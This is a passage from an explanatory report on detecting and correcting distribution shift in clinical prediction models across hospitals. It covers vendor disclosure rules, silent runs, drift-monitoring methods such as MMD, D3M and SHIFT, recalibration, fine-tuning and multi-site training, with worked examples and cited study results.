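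Models do not always drift over short periods. Every week from March to August 2024, Dutta and colleagues checked how well version 2 ranked patients and found no decline, even though its training data came from early 2023. However, five and a half months is too short to reveal a change as gradual as the one in the kidney models. The checks could also have missed drift because they measured ranking, which never declined in the kidney models.

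## How can a hospital tell that a model does not fit its patients?

The surest way to tell is to compare the model's predictions with what happened to the hospital's own patients. A large hospital can do this within months, before any clinician sees a prediction. A small one may need years to collect enough cases, so it must rely more on the developer's documents, results from similar hospitals, and checks that don't use patient outcomes. Those checks can warn earlier, but they can miss concept shift completely.

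### What vendors must disclose

The easiest check is to compare the patients in the training data with those on the ward, looking at their ages, where they came from, how many had the outcome and how often doctors ordered each test. A hospital can only do this if the developer describes the training data.

In the US, federal rules require such a description for some models, but only until December 28, 2026. The rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health-record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, companies whose certified software includes a predictive tool have had to show users 31 "source attributes". These cover the tool's intended population, training data and performance, and how the company will monitor it. Covington's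 *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) adds that they include the process used for external validation. The rules cover only tools supplied as part of certified software, so a hospital that buys a model separately may never have had this information.

ONC ended the requirement in a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), usually called HTI-5. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that a hospital's purchasing and safety teams are the main readers of the descriptions.

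That objection is persuasive for distributional shift. A nurse at the bedside can do little with a description of the training data, but a committee can use it to reject a model before the hospital buys it. Many decision-support tools in health records also fall outside the FDA's device review. From December 28, a hospital will often need a contract that requires the vendor to provide this information. A hospital whose vendor already provides it would do well to save a copy.

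Even a full description of the training data may not reveal every way a hospital's patients differ from those the model was trained on. Patients at two hospitals can have the same average age although one hospital has five times as many patients over 90. A rural hospital also can't learn from the description that its own patients wait two days longer before coming in.

### A silent run

In a silent run, the model receives live data and stores its predictions, but nobody treating patients sees them. The hospital then waits for the outcomes. Wrong predictions can't harm anyone, and alerts can't influence the recorded outcomes. The run also tests the data feed, because laboratory results that arrive late, or under a code the software doesn't recognise, will make the predictions worse, as they would in real use.

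Testing the model on past records is quicker than a silent run and can cover several years at once. But those records may include results that staff entered or corrected after the model would have made its prediction, so a good result doesn't replace the silent run.

The hospital should check discrimination, calibration and the number of alerts, each for separate groups of patients as well as overall. These invented results show why:

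| | Under 70 | 70 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Sepsis cases predicted (sum of all risks) | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Sepsis cases observed | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Alerts | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Correct alerts | 45 | 60 | 105 |

The model overestimates the risk of younger patients by half and underestimates that of older patients by a third. These errors cancel out, so the predicted and actual totals match exactly and the model seems well calibrated. Only 15% of alerts about younger patients are correct, compared with 40% for older ones. Staff on a ward with mostly young patients would soon learn to ignore the alerts, and a geriatric ward would miss a third of its cases.

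### When there are too few cases

A hospital with 600 admissions a year, 3% of them involving sepsis, has 18 sepsis cases a year. Statisticians' usual rule of thumb is that external validation needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. This hospital would need more than five and a half years to reach 100 cases, and by then its patients, its laboratory tests and probably the model would have changed.

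Current guidance replaces the fixed number with a calculation. The hospital decides how precise each measure has to be and works out how many patients that takes. For the ratio of observed to predicted cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly this factor in either direction:

factor = e^(1.96 × √((1 − p) / number of cases))

Here p is the share of patients who have the outcome. The table applies this to the small hospital. It also gives the margin for an AUROC, using a standard formula:

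| Cases | Time needed | If the measured AUROC is 0.80, the true one is probably | If observed cases equal predicted cases, the true ratio is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 year | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.58 |
| 100 | 5.6 years | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.82 to 1.21 |
| 410 | 23 years | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

Even 100 cases leave the average risk uncertain by about a fifth. That estimate may be precise enough for a hospital that only wants to know which patients to watch, but it is too imprecise for one that wants to tell families a percentage. The uncertainty is greater for subgroups. If a third of the 18 patients are over 80, the hospital has six cases a year to judge the model for that age group.

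A year's silent run is still worthwhile. The hospital can measure the alert rate fairly well because it doesn't need to know patients' outcomes. If the model flags 17% of 600 patients, the long-run share is probably between 14% and 20%. The run can also reveal large errors. If the model predicts 18 cases and 36 occur, the true ratio of actual to predicted cases is probably between 1.5 and 2.7, so the model is clearly underestimating the risk. If ten such hospitals pooled their results, they would have 100 cases in under seven months, although the pooled figure could hide one hospital where the model fails.

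### Estimating errors before the outcomes arrive

A hospital can also try to predict a model's performance using only inputs from its own patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) proposes using outcomes from the old hospital to estimate the model's error for each kind of patient, then averaging those errors over the new hospital's patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients under 70 and 20% of older ones. At a city hospital where three-quarters of patients are under 70, it is wrong 12.5% of the time. At a rural hospital where three-quarters are older, the expected error rate is 17.5%.

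The method also corrects for missing outcomes. If doctors at the old hospital tested only half of their older patients for a disease, each older patient with a test result counts twice. This weighting assumes that tested and untested patients with the same inputs have the same risk, which is doubtful where doctors test the patients who worry them. In experiments with eICU, a database of US intensive care records, the method's estimates were closer to the model's true error than those from methods that corrected only for the patient mix or only for missing outcomes.

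The more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes there is no concept shift. Ulichney and Coston note that nobody can test this assumption directly from such data. The calculation also requires the old hospital to have had some patients of every kind the new one treats. A low estimated error is therefore a reason to go ahead with a silent run, but it can't replace one.

### How unusual is each patient?

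A related approach scores each local patient's similarity to the training data, usually by training a simple model to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means the two groups look alike, and one near 1 means they hardly overlap. But each comparison requires both hospitals' records in one place, and developers may be unable to share theirs.

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. A network trained on the developer's patients learns which combinations of values are normal for them, so it rebuilds records like theirs well and unusual ones badly. The rebuilding error is the patient's dissimilarity score. The developer needs to train the autoencoder only once and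 can then send it to any hospital without sending patient records.

The researchers tested the idea on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They trained a model on four of the hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. In four of the five tests, the model did worse than it had at the hospitals it was trained on. When the researchers weighted the new hospital's patients to resemble the training patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of those four hospitals. It remained at Hospital 5, where the model may have had some other fault. Practice also differed there, with only 56% of procedures going through an artery in the groin, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere.

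Azizmalayeri and colleagues then divided each hospital's patients into similar and dissimilar groups. Errors were much larger among the dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. They suggest using the model but withholding its predictions for dissimilar patients where that group was small, and recommend adapting the model where it was large.

Part of that difference may come from the measure of error, the Brier score, which depends on the patients' risk. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of about 0.03 for patients with a 3% risk of death and 0.08 for patients with a 9% risk. Unusual patients are often sicker, so predictions for them can score worse even when they are just as well calibrated. A hospital should therefore also compare predicted with observed deaths in each group.

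### Monitoring without outcomes

Once clinicians use a model, a hospital can watch for changes in the incoming data without waiting to learn what happened to the patients. A typical system works like this:

1. It stores a reference sample of patients from the training data or from a period when the model worked well.
2. It reduces each patient's record to the model's output. A record may hold hundreds of values, and statistical tests are weak when they have to compare so many at once. The output also gives little weight to changes in values that the model hardly uses.
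3. It compares the old outputs with recent ones by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. It repeats the comparison in a rolling window, for example on the latest 14 days of patients, moving forward one day at a time.

MMD starts from a similarity between any two outputs, which is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its square is:

MMD² = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

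If both samples come from the same distribution, all three averages are about the same and the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the result is 0.30. To test whether a result that large could be due to chance, the software can shuffle the patients between the two samples many times and count how often it gets a value at least as large. MMD can also detect changes that the simpler method of comparing average predictions would miss, such as when the average stays at 5% but the model gives more patients a very high or very low risk.

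A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed, or about four with a threshold of 1%. They would tend to cluster because consecutive 14-day windows share most of their patients. Small hospitals also have too few patients to detect any but the largest changes. A hospital with 600 admissions a year has about 23 patients in each window.

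### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system on the records of 143,049 adults who spent at least a day on a general medicine ward at one of seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, the model used 91 inputs, mostly laboratory tests and administrative data, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers first compared several detection methods on artificial shifts, such as random noise added to the data. The best method reduced the records to the model's outputs and compared those outputs by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

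They then looked for shifts that a hospital might really meet:

| What differed | Did the system detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Age under 65 | Yes, and more strongly in younger groups |
| Sex | No |
| Admission from a nursing home or an acute care centre | Yes |
| Academic model used at community hospitals | No |
| Community model used at academic hospitals | Yes |
| Fewer tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) at one hospital | Yes |
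| Fewer D-dimer tests (used to look for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Covid-19 pandemic | Not overall, but yes in April 2020 |

The change in troponin test made no detectable difference to the model's predictions, perhaps because the model had 90 other inputs. Finlayson and colleagues warn that newer troponin tests change what a positive result means, and they may still be right for a model that relies heavily on troponin. A rolling window detected the Covid-19 shift, which came with the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, but a comparison over the whole period missed it.

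The detected shifts coincided with worse performance, and the drop was far larger for some groups of patients than for others. After the change in BNP testing, the AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for cancers. (The paper gives conflicting dates for the two changes, one in about 2015 and the other in about 2018.) Doctors had ordered fewer tests, so a missing result probably came to mean something different. The reported error margins for these losses are small, but they reflect only the variation between five training runs of the same model. They don't account for the number of patients in each group, so the true losses could be quite different.

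Subasri and colleagues also compared ways of training a model for use at several hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the difference is too small to mean much. Transfer learning, in which a model trained elsewhere is briefly trained further on local data, helped at every hospital but one when the initial training used hospitals of the same type. At the exception, Hospital 2, leaving out Hospital 3's data worked best. The two hospitals differed by 17 percentage points in their share of patients from a diagnostic group that was mostly palliative care patients, for whom the model was least accurate.

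More data was not always better. Adding more and more community patients steadily worsened performance at the academic hospitals.

The researchers also simulated daily use from March 2019 to August 2020. Retraining the model when the system detected a shift worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals. The best version checked 1,000 patient encounters at a time for a shift and retrained on the last 60 days of data. Training on longer periods made the model lose what it had learned earlier. A hospital with 600 admissions a year would need 20 months to collect 1,000 encounters.

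The size of the gain is unclear. The paper reports that triggered retraining raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so a gain of 0.44 would mean the unchanged model scored 0.56 at most. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups, so the figure seems likely to be a misprint. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months that they used to measure the gain, which would make it look larger. The study is reasonable evidence that triggered retraining helped, but the figure is too unreliable for a hospital to use in planning.

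### Do academic models fail elsewhere?

A model can do worse when it moves from community hospitals to academic ones, although people often warn of the reverse, that models from big teaching hospitals will fail in ordinary ones. When a model trained at community hospitals in Toronto moved to academic ones, its AUROC for patients aged 65 or over fell by 0.05. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. That area summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, so it would fall if deaths were rarer among younger patients at the academic hospitals, even if the model ranked them better.

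The two patient groups differ by the same amount in both directions, so a result that appears in only one direction must come from the models. The academic model apparently learned relationships that also held for community patients, while the community model learned some that did not hold for patients in the academic group.

The researchers mention that community hospitals admitted more people from nursing homes, about 1.8 times the share at academic hospitals by the paper's figures. A simpler explanation for the academic model's advantage is that it was trained on 2.35 times as many encounters, from five hospitals instead of two. If so, a community model trained on equally large and varied data might transfer just as well.

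This would also fit the results from the Mayo Clinic's network, where the model from the Rochester referral centre did badly in a four-bed department in New Prague and the model trained on all five sites did well. Rochester's model was trained on data from one unusual hospital, whereas Toronto's academic model was trained on data from five. A buyer would learn more by asking how many hospitals supplied the training data, and whether any resembled its own, than by asking whether they were academic.

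The Toronto result is still weak evidence about rural hospitals. The community hospitals in the study were in the same metropolitan area and provincial health system as the academic ones, and the researchers had the data in a common format.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

A detected shift may do no harm. The sepsis model in the earlier example is right about both younger and older patients. If it were moved from the city to a rural hospital with many older patients, its outputs would change a great deal, and the monitoring system would raise an alarm although every prediction was right. A hospital that retrained the model each time this happened would waste effort and might make the model worse.

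The reverse error, missing a harmful shift, is more dangerous. Because the model's output depends only on a patient's inputs, the distribution of outputs stays the same if the distribution of inputs, P(x), does, even if P(y | x) changes. If rural patients began waiting longer before they came in but their records looked the same, their risk would rise while MMD stayed near zero. No test that uses only inputs and the model's outputs can detect this kind of concept shift.

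Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, address the false alarms. Their method, D3M, flags a shift only if it makes slightly different versions of the same model disagree. The developer trains the last layer of a neural network so that it describes a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Software can then draw many versions of the model from that range. For a batch of m patients, it calculates how often each version k differs from the main model, and keeps the largest value:

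maximum disagreement = max over k of (patients for whom version k and the main model differ) / m

The hospital first measures the largest disagreement among the model's versions in each of many batches of familiar patients. If it is below 10% in 95 of every 100 such batches, a new batch with 15% disagreement sets off an alarm. A shift towards patients on whom all the versions agree does not set off the alarm. The hospital can run this test without patient outcomes or the training data.

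Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart disease records from different hospitals, tissue slides, everyday photographs, and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report that it raised few false alarms when a shift was harmless and was competitive with other methods at detecting harmful shifts. They also prove that the method works under certain assumptions about the shift. These assumptions matter because versions of a model can agree and still be wrong. If the inputs look the same and only the risk has changed, the versions will disagree no more than before.

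D3M also requires a neural network that the developer has built in this way. A hospital couldn't add it to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which consists of decision trees.

To detect concept shift, a hospital has to keep collecting outcomes after the silent run ends. Even a small hospital can notice a large change. If the model predicts nine cases of sepsis in six months and 18 occur, chance alone would produce 18 or more only about once in 200 times. The comparison becomes harder once staff act on alerts, because prompt treatment can prevent the outcome that the model predicted. It remains fairly reliable among patients who did not set off an alert, since the model did not change their treatment. They are also the patients whose risk the model would underestimate after an invisible shift such as the longer delay.

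### Finding the patients who lose out

When outcomes are available, the next step is to find out which patients are affected. SHIFT, the method that traced a fall in a readmission model's accuracy to how two hospitals counted emergency visits, works in two stages. It first tests whether any sizeable group of patients has lost more accuracy than the hospital will accept. To prevent alarms about trivial changes, the user sets the minimum group size and accuracy loss in advance, for example 5% of patients and five percentage points.

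SHIFT divides each loss into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to concept shift. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of a group's patients at the old hospital and 18% at the new one. Suppose also that it would be wrong about 13% of the new patients if the inputs and outcome were still related as they were at the old hospital. Covariate shift then accounts for three percentage points of the loss and concept shift for five. The second stage looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. Software searches for the affected group in one part of the data and tests it on another, so a chance pattern is unlikely to pass.

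Singh and colleagues compared SHIFT with MMD in simulations where only one subgroup changed, using 8,000 records from the old setting and 8,000 from the new. When the change was concept shift, SHIFT detected it 56% of the time and MMD 6%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. For covariate shift, the rates were 94% and 46%. SHIFT was clearly better, but it still missed nearly half of the concept shifts. A hospital with 600 admissions a year would also need more than 13 years to collect 8,000 new records.

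The researchers also tried SHIFT on a model that used census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. In Louisiana its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and by 19.4% in a group making up half the population. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for the affected group raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.73 when they retrained it for everyone. The margins of error overlap, so the targeted update may not be better.

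A good average can also mislead a hospital that is choosing between models. Researchers have often found that the models that do best in one setting also do best in another, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) that this pattern often comes from averaging over very different cases. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches the new setting for groups of cases in which the order reverses. The researchers trained thousands of models on data from the first setting, tested them in the second, and looked for cases that the best models tended to get wrong (MIT EECS, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*).

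With chest X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. According to MIT EECS, the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data, depending on the case. A simple example shows how the figure can reach 75%. Suppose one group makes up three-quarters of patients. Model A is right about 80% of that group and 96% of the other patients, while model B is right about 82% of that group and 80% of the others. Model A has the better average, 84% against 81.5%, but is less accurate for the group that makes up 75% of patients.

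An algorithm that searches for reversals among thousands of models and many images will probably find some by chance. Some of the groups the researchers found share a recognisable diagnosis, so chance is a less likely explanation for those. The researchers also tried to separate shortcuts from cases that are just hard to classify. The method needs outcomes and far more models than any hospital has, so it is better suited to developers and researchers, who can publish the groups they find. A hospital comparing two or three products can then check each product on those groups during the silent run.

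## What can be done when a model does not fit?

When a model fits poorly, a hospital should first look for a fault in the data, such as a misread laboratory code or a monitor that gives different readings. Correcting the fault takes little effort and may be enough. If the data are right, the hospital can change the alert threshold, adjust the predicted risks, retrain part or all of the model, or leave it switched off. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cautions against updating a model before measuring its performance on the new patients, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the update helped.

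| Remedy | Local data needed | What it repairs | What it leaves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the alert threshold | Predictions to control the number of alerts, outcomes to control missed cases | Too many or too few alerts | Predicted risks and ranking |
| Recalibrate the intercept | Enough outcomes to measure the average error | Prevalence shift, and any other change that multiplies everyone's odds equally | Risks that are too extreme, and ranking |
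| Recalibrate intercept and slope | Enough outcomes to compare high-risk with low-risk patients | The same, plus risks that are too extreme or too cautious throughout | Ranking, and any single input whose effect has changed |
| Fine-tune | Enough outcomes to adjust the effects of individual inputs | Covariate shift and some concept shift | Large changes that few local patients reveal |
| Retrain | Enough outcomes to learn every effect from the beginning | Most concept shift | Missing inputs and badly recorded outcomes |
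| Decline to use the model | None, though the decision needs evidence | Harm from wrong predictions | Whatever was lacking in care without the model |

A new threshold changes which patients trigger an alert, but not their predicted risks or how the model ranks them. This can be enough for a hospital that uses the model only to choose whom to watch, provided the model ranks patients well. If the ranking is close to chance, a threshold low enough to catch most cases will flag most patients on the ward.

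### Recalibrating with one number

Intercept recalibration adds the same constant, a, to every patient's logit (the logarithm of the odds):

new logit = old logit + a

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, describe a model that predicts whether someone newly diagnosed with COPD, a progressive lung disease, will be alive five years later. They fitted it to 50,985 patients from English regions other than London, diagnosed between 2004 and 2012, and tested it on 1,492 Londoners diagnosed in roughly the next two years. The model predicted that 75% of the Londoners would survive five years, but 81% did.

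If every Londoner had a predicted survival of 75%, the odds would have to rise from 3 to 4.26, and a would be ln(4.26 / 3), or 0.35. But predictions vary between patients, and adding a constant hardly changes those already near 100%. Software therefore searches for the value of a that makes the average prediction match the observed survival rate. Here a is about 0.455, which multiplies everyone's odds of survival by e^0.455, or 1.58. A predicted survival of 50% becomes 61%, 75% becomes 83%, and 95% becomes 97%.

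Recalibration uses the gap between predictions and outcomes, so it does not correct for the same cause twice. The prevalence correction described earlier can do so because it relies on disease rates alone.

The London gap probably has two causes. Recent patients across all the English regions studied survived more often than predicted, by three percentage points, so about half of the gap may reflect survival improving over time, and the rest something specific to London. A developer can correct part of the drift over time without new data. When Elayan and colleagues adjusted the model to the most recent patients in the original dataset, it underestimated later patients' survival by less than one percentage point instead of three.

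A small hospital may have too few cases to estimate the constant reliably. For the hospital with 18 sepsis cases a year, the margin of error is as large as the London correction.

When a model's predicted risks are adjusted, its alert threshold has to change too. *Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* describes a model for depressive symptoms that flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 11.7%. Among 135 patients at a Chinese hospital, it caught 84% of those with symptoms and wrongly flagged half of the others. When the researchers raised the model's intercept but kept the old threshold, it flagged everyone. By my calculation from the published figures, flagging the same patients as before would have required a threshold of about 56%.

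### Recalibrating with two numbers

Intercept-and-slope recalibration also multiplies the logit by a constant, b:

new logit = a + b × old logit

The ideal values are an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 1. A slope below 1 means that the original predictions were too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%. Overfitting often causes this problem. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* warns that changing only the intercept is usually not enough for a model originally built on a small sample.

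A hospital can choose between the two methods by looking at the slope. In *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City*, a score for cardiac arrest patients in Taiwan underestimated the odds of regaining a pulse by a factor of two, but its slope was 0.90, close enough to 1 that chance could explain the difference. Adjusting the intercept alone would probably be enough there. For a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, changing the intercept corrected the average risk, but the slope stayed wrong until the researchers adjusted it too. The final slope was exactly 1, but fitting both numbers guarantees that result on the patients used for the fit.

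As long as b is positive, neither method changes the order of patients, so neither can improve the AUROC. They also can't correct an input whose effect has reversed. In the Saga falls model, emergency admission raised the predicted risk when it should have lowered it. Any a and b that improved the predictions for emergency patients would also change the predictions for everyone else.

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated how well the methods cope with different shifts. When only the outcome rate differed, recalibrating the intercept worked well. The table shows a harder case, in which the patient mix, the outcome rate and the effect of one input all differed. Local patients made up a quarter of the data, and their number just met the usual minimum for building a model.

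| Method | Median calibration slope | Range in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| New model from local patients only | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| Model from all patients, with the intercept recalibrated locally | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Model from all patients, with intercept and slope recalibrated locally | 0.95 | 0.72 to 1.24 |
| Model from all patients, with more weight on outside patients who resemble local ones | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

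Adjusting the slope gave the best typical result but also the widest range, so a hospital could end up with a slope well above or below 1. Elayan and colleagues consider weighting a reliable choice when the kind of shift is unknown. However, in their COPD study, weighting gave a slope of 0.77 for 235 patients in North East England, where the unadjusted model already had a slope of 1.01.

### Fine-tuning and retraining

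Fine-tuning starts from the imported model and lets local data change the effects of individual inputs. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, do this for a linear model by choosing the weights that minimise:

error on local patients + α × squared distance from the imported weights

A large α keeps the model close to the original, and a small one lets local data change it more. If the Saga model's weight for emergency admission is 0.44 and the right local value is about −1.1, data from a few hundred patients might lower the weight to zero, and data from several thousand might move it most of the way to −1.1. For models made of decision trees, the researchers keep the rules each tree uses to sort patients into groups and re-estimate only the prediction for each group.

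One study used intensive care records from about 400,000 patients in nine databases to find out when a model trained elsewhere is worth using. When a hospital had data from very few of its own patients, the imported model worked best unchanged. With more local patients, fine-tuning the model worked best, and with very many, a model trained only on local patients did as well or better. For most of the six main databases, the outside data were as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 of its own. For a Chinese children's hospital, data from mostly adult units were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting laboratory values.

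Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, found that local data sufficed with far fewer patients. They predicted deaths in intensive care in Dresden, using models trained with and without records from Boston. Local data alone worked better from about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a moderately flexible model and 4,250 for boosted trees. One likely reason for the difference is that they added some 56,000 Boston patients directly to the training data, which can outweigh a small local sample, whereas fine-tuning trains the model on local patients last.

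Training a new model on very few patients can be worse than leaving the imported model unchanged. Elayan and colleagues trained a local model on the 235 patients from North East England, and its calibration slope was 0.29. When that model predicts odds of nine to one, the true odds are closer to two to one. Its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the imported model.

Fine-tuning helped at most of the Toronto hospitals described earlier, and all four health systems that did well with version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had trained it locally. But retraining can't supply an input that the software doesn't accept, and a model retrained on records that miss half of dementia cases will miss them too. If staff have been acting on alerts, the new model may also rate the patients it used to flag as low-risk, because treatment prevented the outcome. The hospital must also set aside some patients'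 records for testing, which leaves fewer for training.

### Two small hospitals in Tennessee

The hospitals most likely to need an adjustment may be the least able to make one. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a network in Middle Tennessee with an urban academic centre and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural areas. All three use the LACE+ index, which estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned readmission or death within 30 days of discharge. The researchers collected its predictions from August 2021 to December 2024, recalibrated them on one year's patients and tested them on later ones. They compared the number of patients available with the number that statistical guidelines require for recalibration:

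| Hospital | Patients required | Patients available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic centre | 14,244 | 42,303 | 0.63 |
| Small hospital 1 | 16,461 | 3,187 | 0.68 |
| Small hospital 2 | 15,299 | 905 | 0.56 |

At their recent patient numbers, one small hospital would need nearly four years to reach the requirement and the other more than eleven. The requirement is probably so high because LACE+ separates patients poorly. Most predictions lie close together, which makes a slope hard to estimate. In the study's simulations, where the model had an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, the requirement was between 3,400 and 7,000.

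A correction fitted at the academic centre left both small hospitals with worse calibration than the centre. Pooling data from all three hospitals hardly helped, because 88% to 97% of the patients came from the centre. Corrections fitted to each small hospital's own patients came closer to ideal calibration but varied more from year to year. Local data can therefore be useful even when there are too few records to meet the guideline. Repeating local records to reach the recommended number worked at the first small hospital but not at the second, where the researchers suspect overfitting.

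Brown and colleagues conclude that calibration worsened more than discrimination. That is a fair conclusion for the first small hospital, which had the best AUROC of the three. The second small hospital had an AUROC of 0.56, which is a serious problem in itself, and recalibration cannot raise the AUROC.

The researchers also tested synthetic data, which are artificial patient records generated by a model trained on real ones. They used the eICU records to simulate networks of hospitals, and measured how far each correction was from the ideal intercept and slope. According to the abstract, records generated by deep learning were the most effective, but the results in the main tables are mixed. At one small southern site, the distance was 0.77 with local data alone, 0.39 with synthetic records, and 0.16 with real data pooled from every site. When the researchers drew hospitals at random, synthetic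 records beat both local and pooled data at three of the six smaller sites shown, but chance could explain the margins.

This is unsurprising, because a generator trained on 905 patients has no information about the 14,000 it is meant to substitute for. A generator trained on the whole network can use patterns from larger hospitals, but so can ordinary pooling, and both depend on those patterns holding at the small site.

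The study's 2025 preprint was titled *Rural Medical Centers Struggle to Produce Well-Calibrated Clinical Prediction Models*. The published title uses "community" instead of "rural", which fits the evidence better. Both small hospitals are rural, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a rural setting from that of having few patients. A shortage of patients would affect a small urban hospital just as much.

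### Making a model robust in advance

Developers can instead try to build a model that needs less repair, most simply by training it on data from many hospitals. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, used 334,812 intensive care stays from four databases in Europe and the US to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. Models trained on one database lost up to 0.21 in AUROC when tested on another. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth did about as well as the best single-database model, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This is useful because a hospital can't know beforehand which single source would suit it best. But the pooled models often overestimated risk, so they would still need recalibration.

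Domain generalisation methods use the differences between training hospitals to prepare a model for hospitals outside the training data, usually by favouring relationships that hold at all the training hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five such methods, and none consistently beat ordinary training on pooled data. Two of the five were VREx, which penalises uneven performance across the training databases, and GroupDRO, which concentrates on the database where the model does worst. These are their AUROCs for kidney injury:

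| Database left out for testing | Ordinary training | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
| Bern, Switzerland | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| US hospitals (eICU) | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| Boston | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

VREx helped a lot in Bern but hurt performance everywhere else, and a hospital without outcome data would not know whether to expect help or harm. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than ordinary training but was significantly better in only two of 12 tests.

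An earlier study, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), tested eight methods on data that included intensive care data from different US regions. According to Rockenschaub and colleagues, ordinary models already transferred so well between the regions that they left little to improve. They suggest that in a database of more than 200 hospitals, nearly every test hospital resembles one in the training data.

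Some researchers do report gains. In *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025), a basic model for predicting readmission had an AUROC of 0.51 on hospitals outside its training data. The researchers' own method raised this to 0.62, and the ceiling was 0.69. A method has more room to help when ordinary training fails almost completely, as it did there.

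The nine-database study by Londschien and colleagues also found a gain, though a small one. Their method, anchor regression, adds a penalty for each training database:

penalty = (γ − 1) × (sum of errors)² / number of patients

Suppose a model's prediction is off by 2 units for each of 100 patients. If half the predictions are too high and half too low, the errors cancel and there is no penalty. If all are too high, the penalty with γ = 4 is 3 × 200² / 100, or 1,200, which is three times the ordinary squared error. The penalty therefore discourages relationships that make the model systematically wrong at one site. It typically reduced the squared error by 1% to 3% at the sites where it helped. In some cases, a hospital would have needed about twice as many local patients to match the improved model. But the best γ depends on how unusual the new hospital is, and the researchers found no reliable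 way to choose it in advance.

### Choosing inputs by their causes

Anchor regression is a statistical method for finding stable relationships. A developer can also reason about which relationships should be stable. For example, drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, but the link between those drugs and death depends on which patients doctors give them to, which can differ between hospitals.

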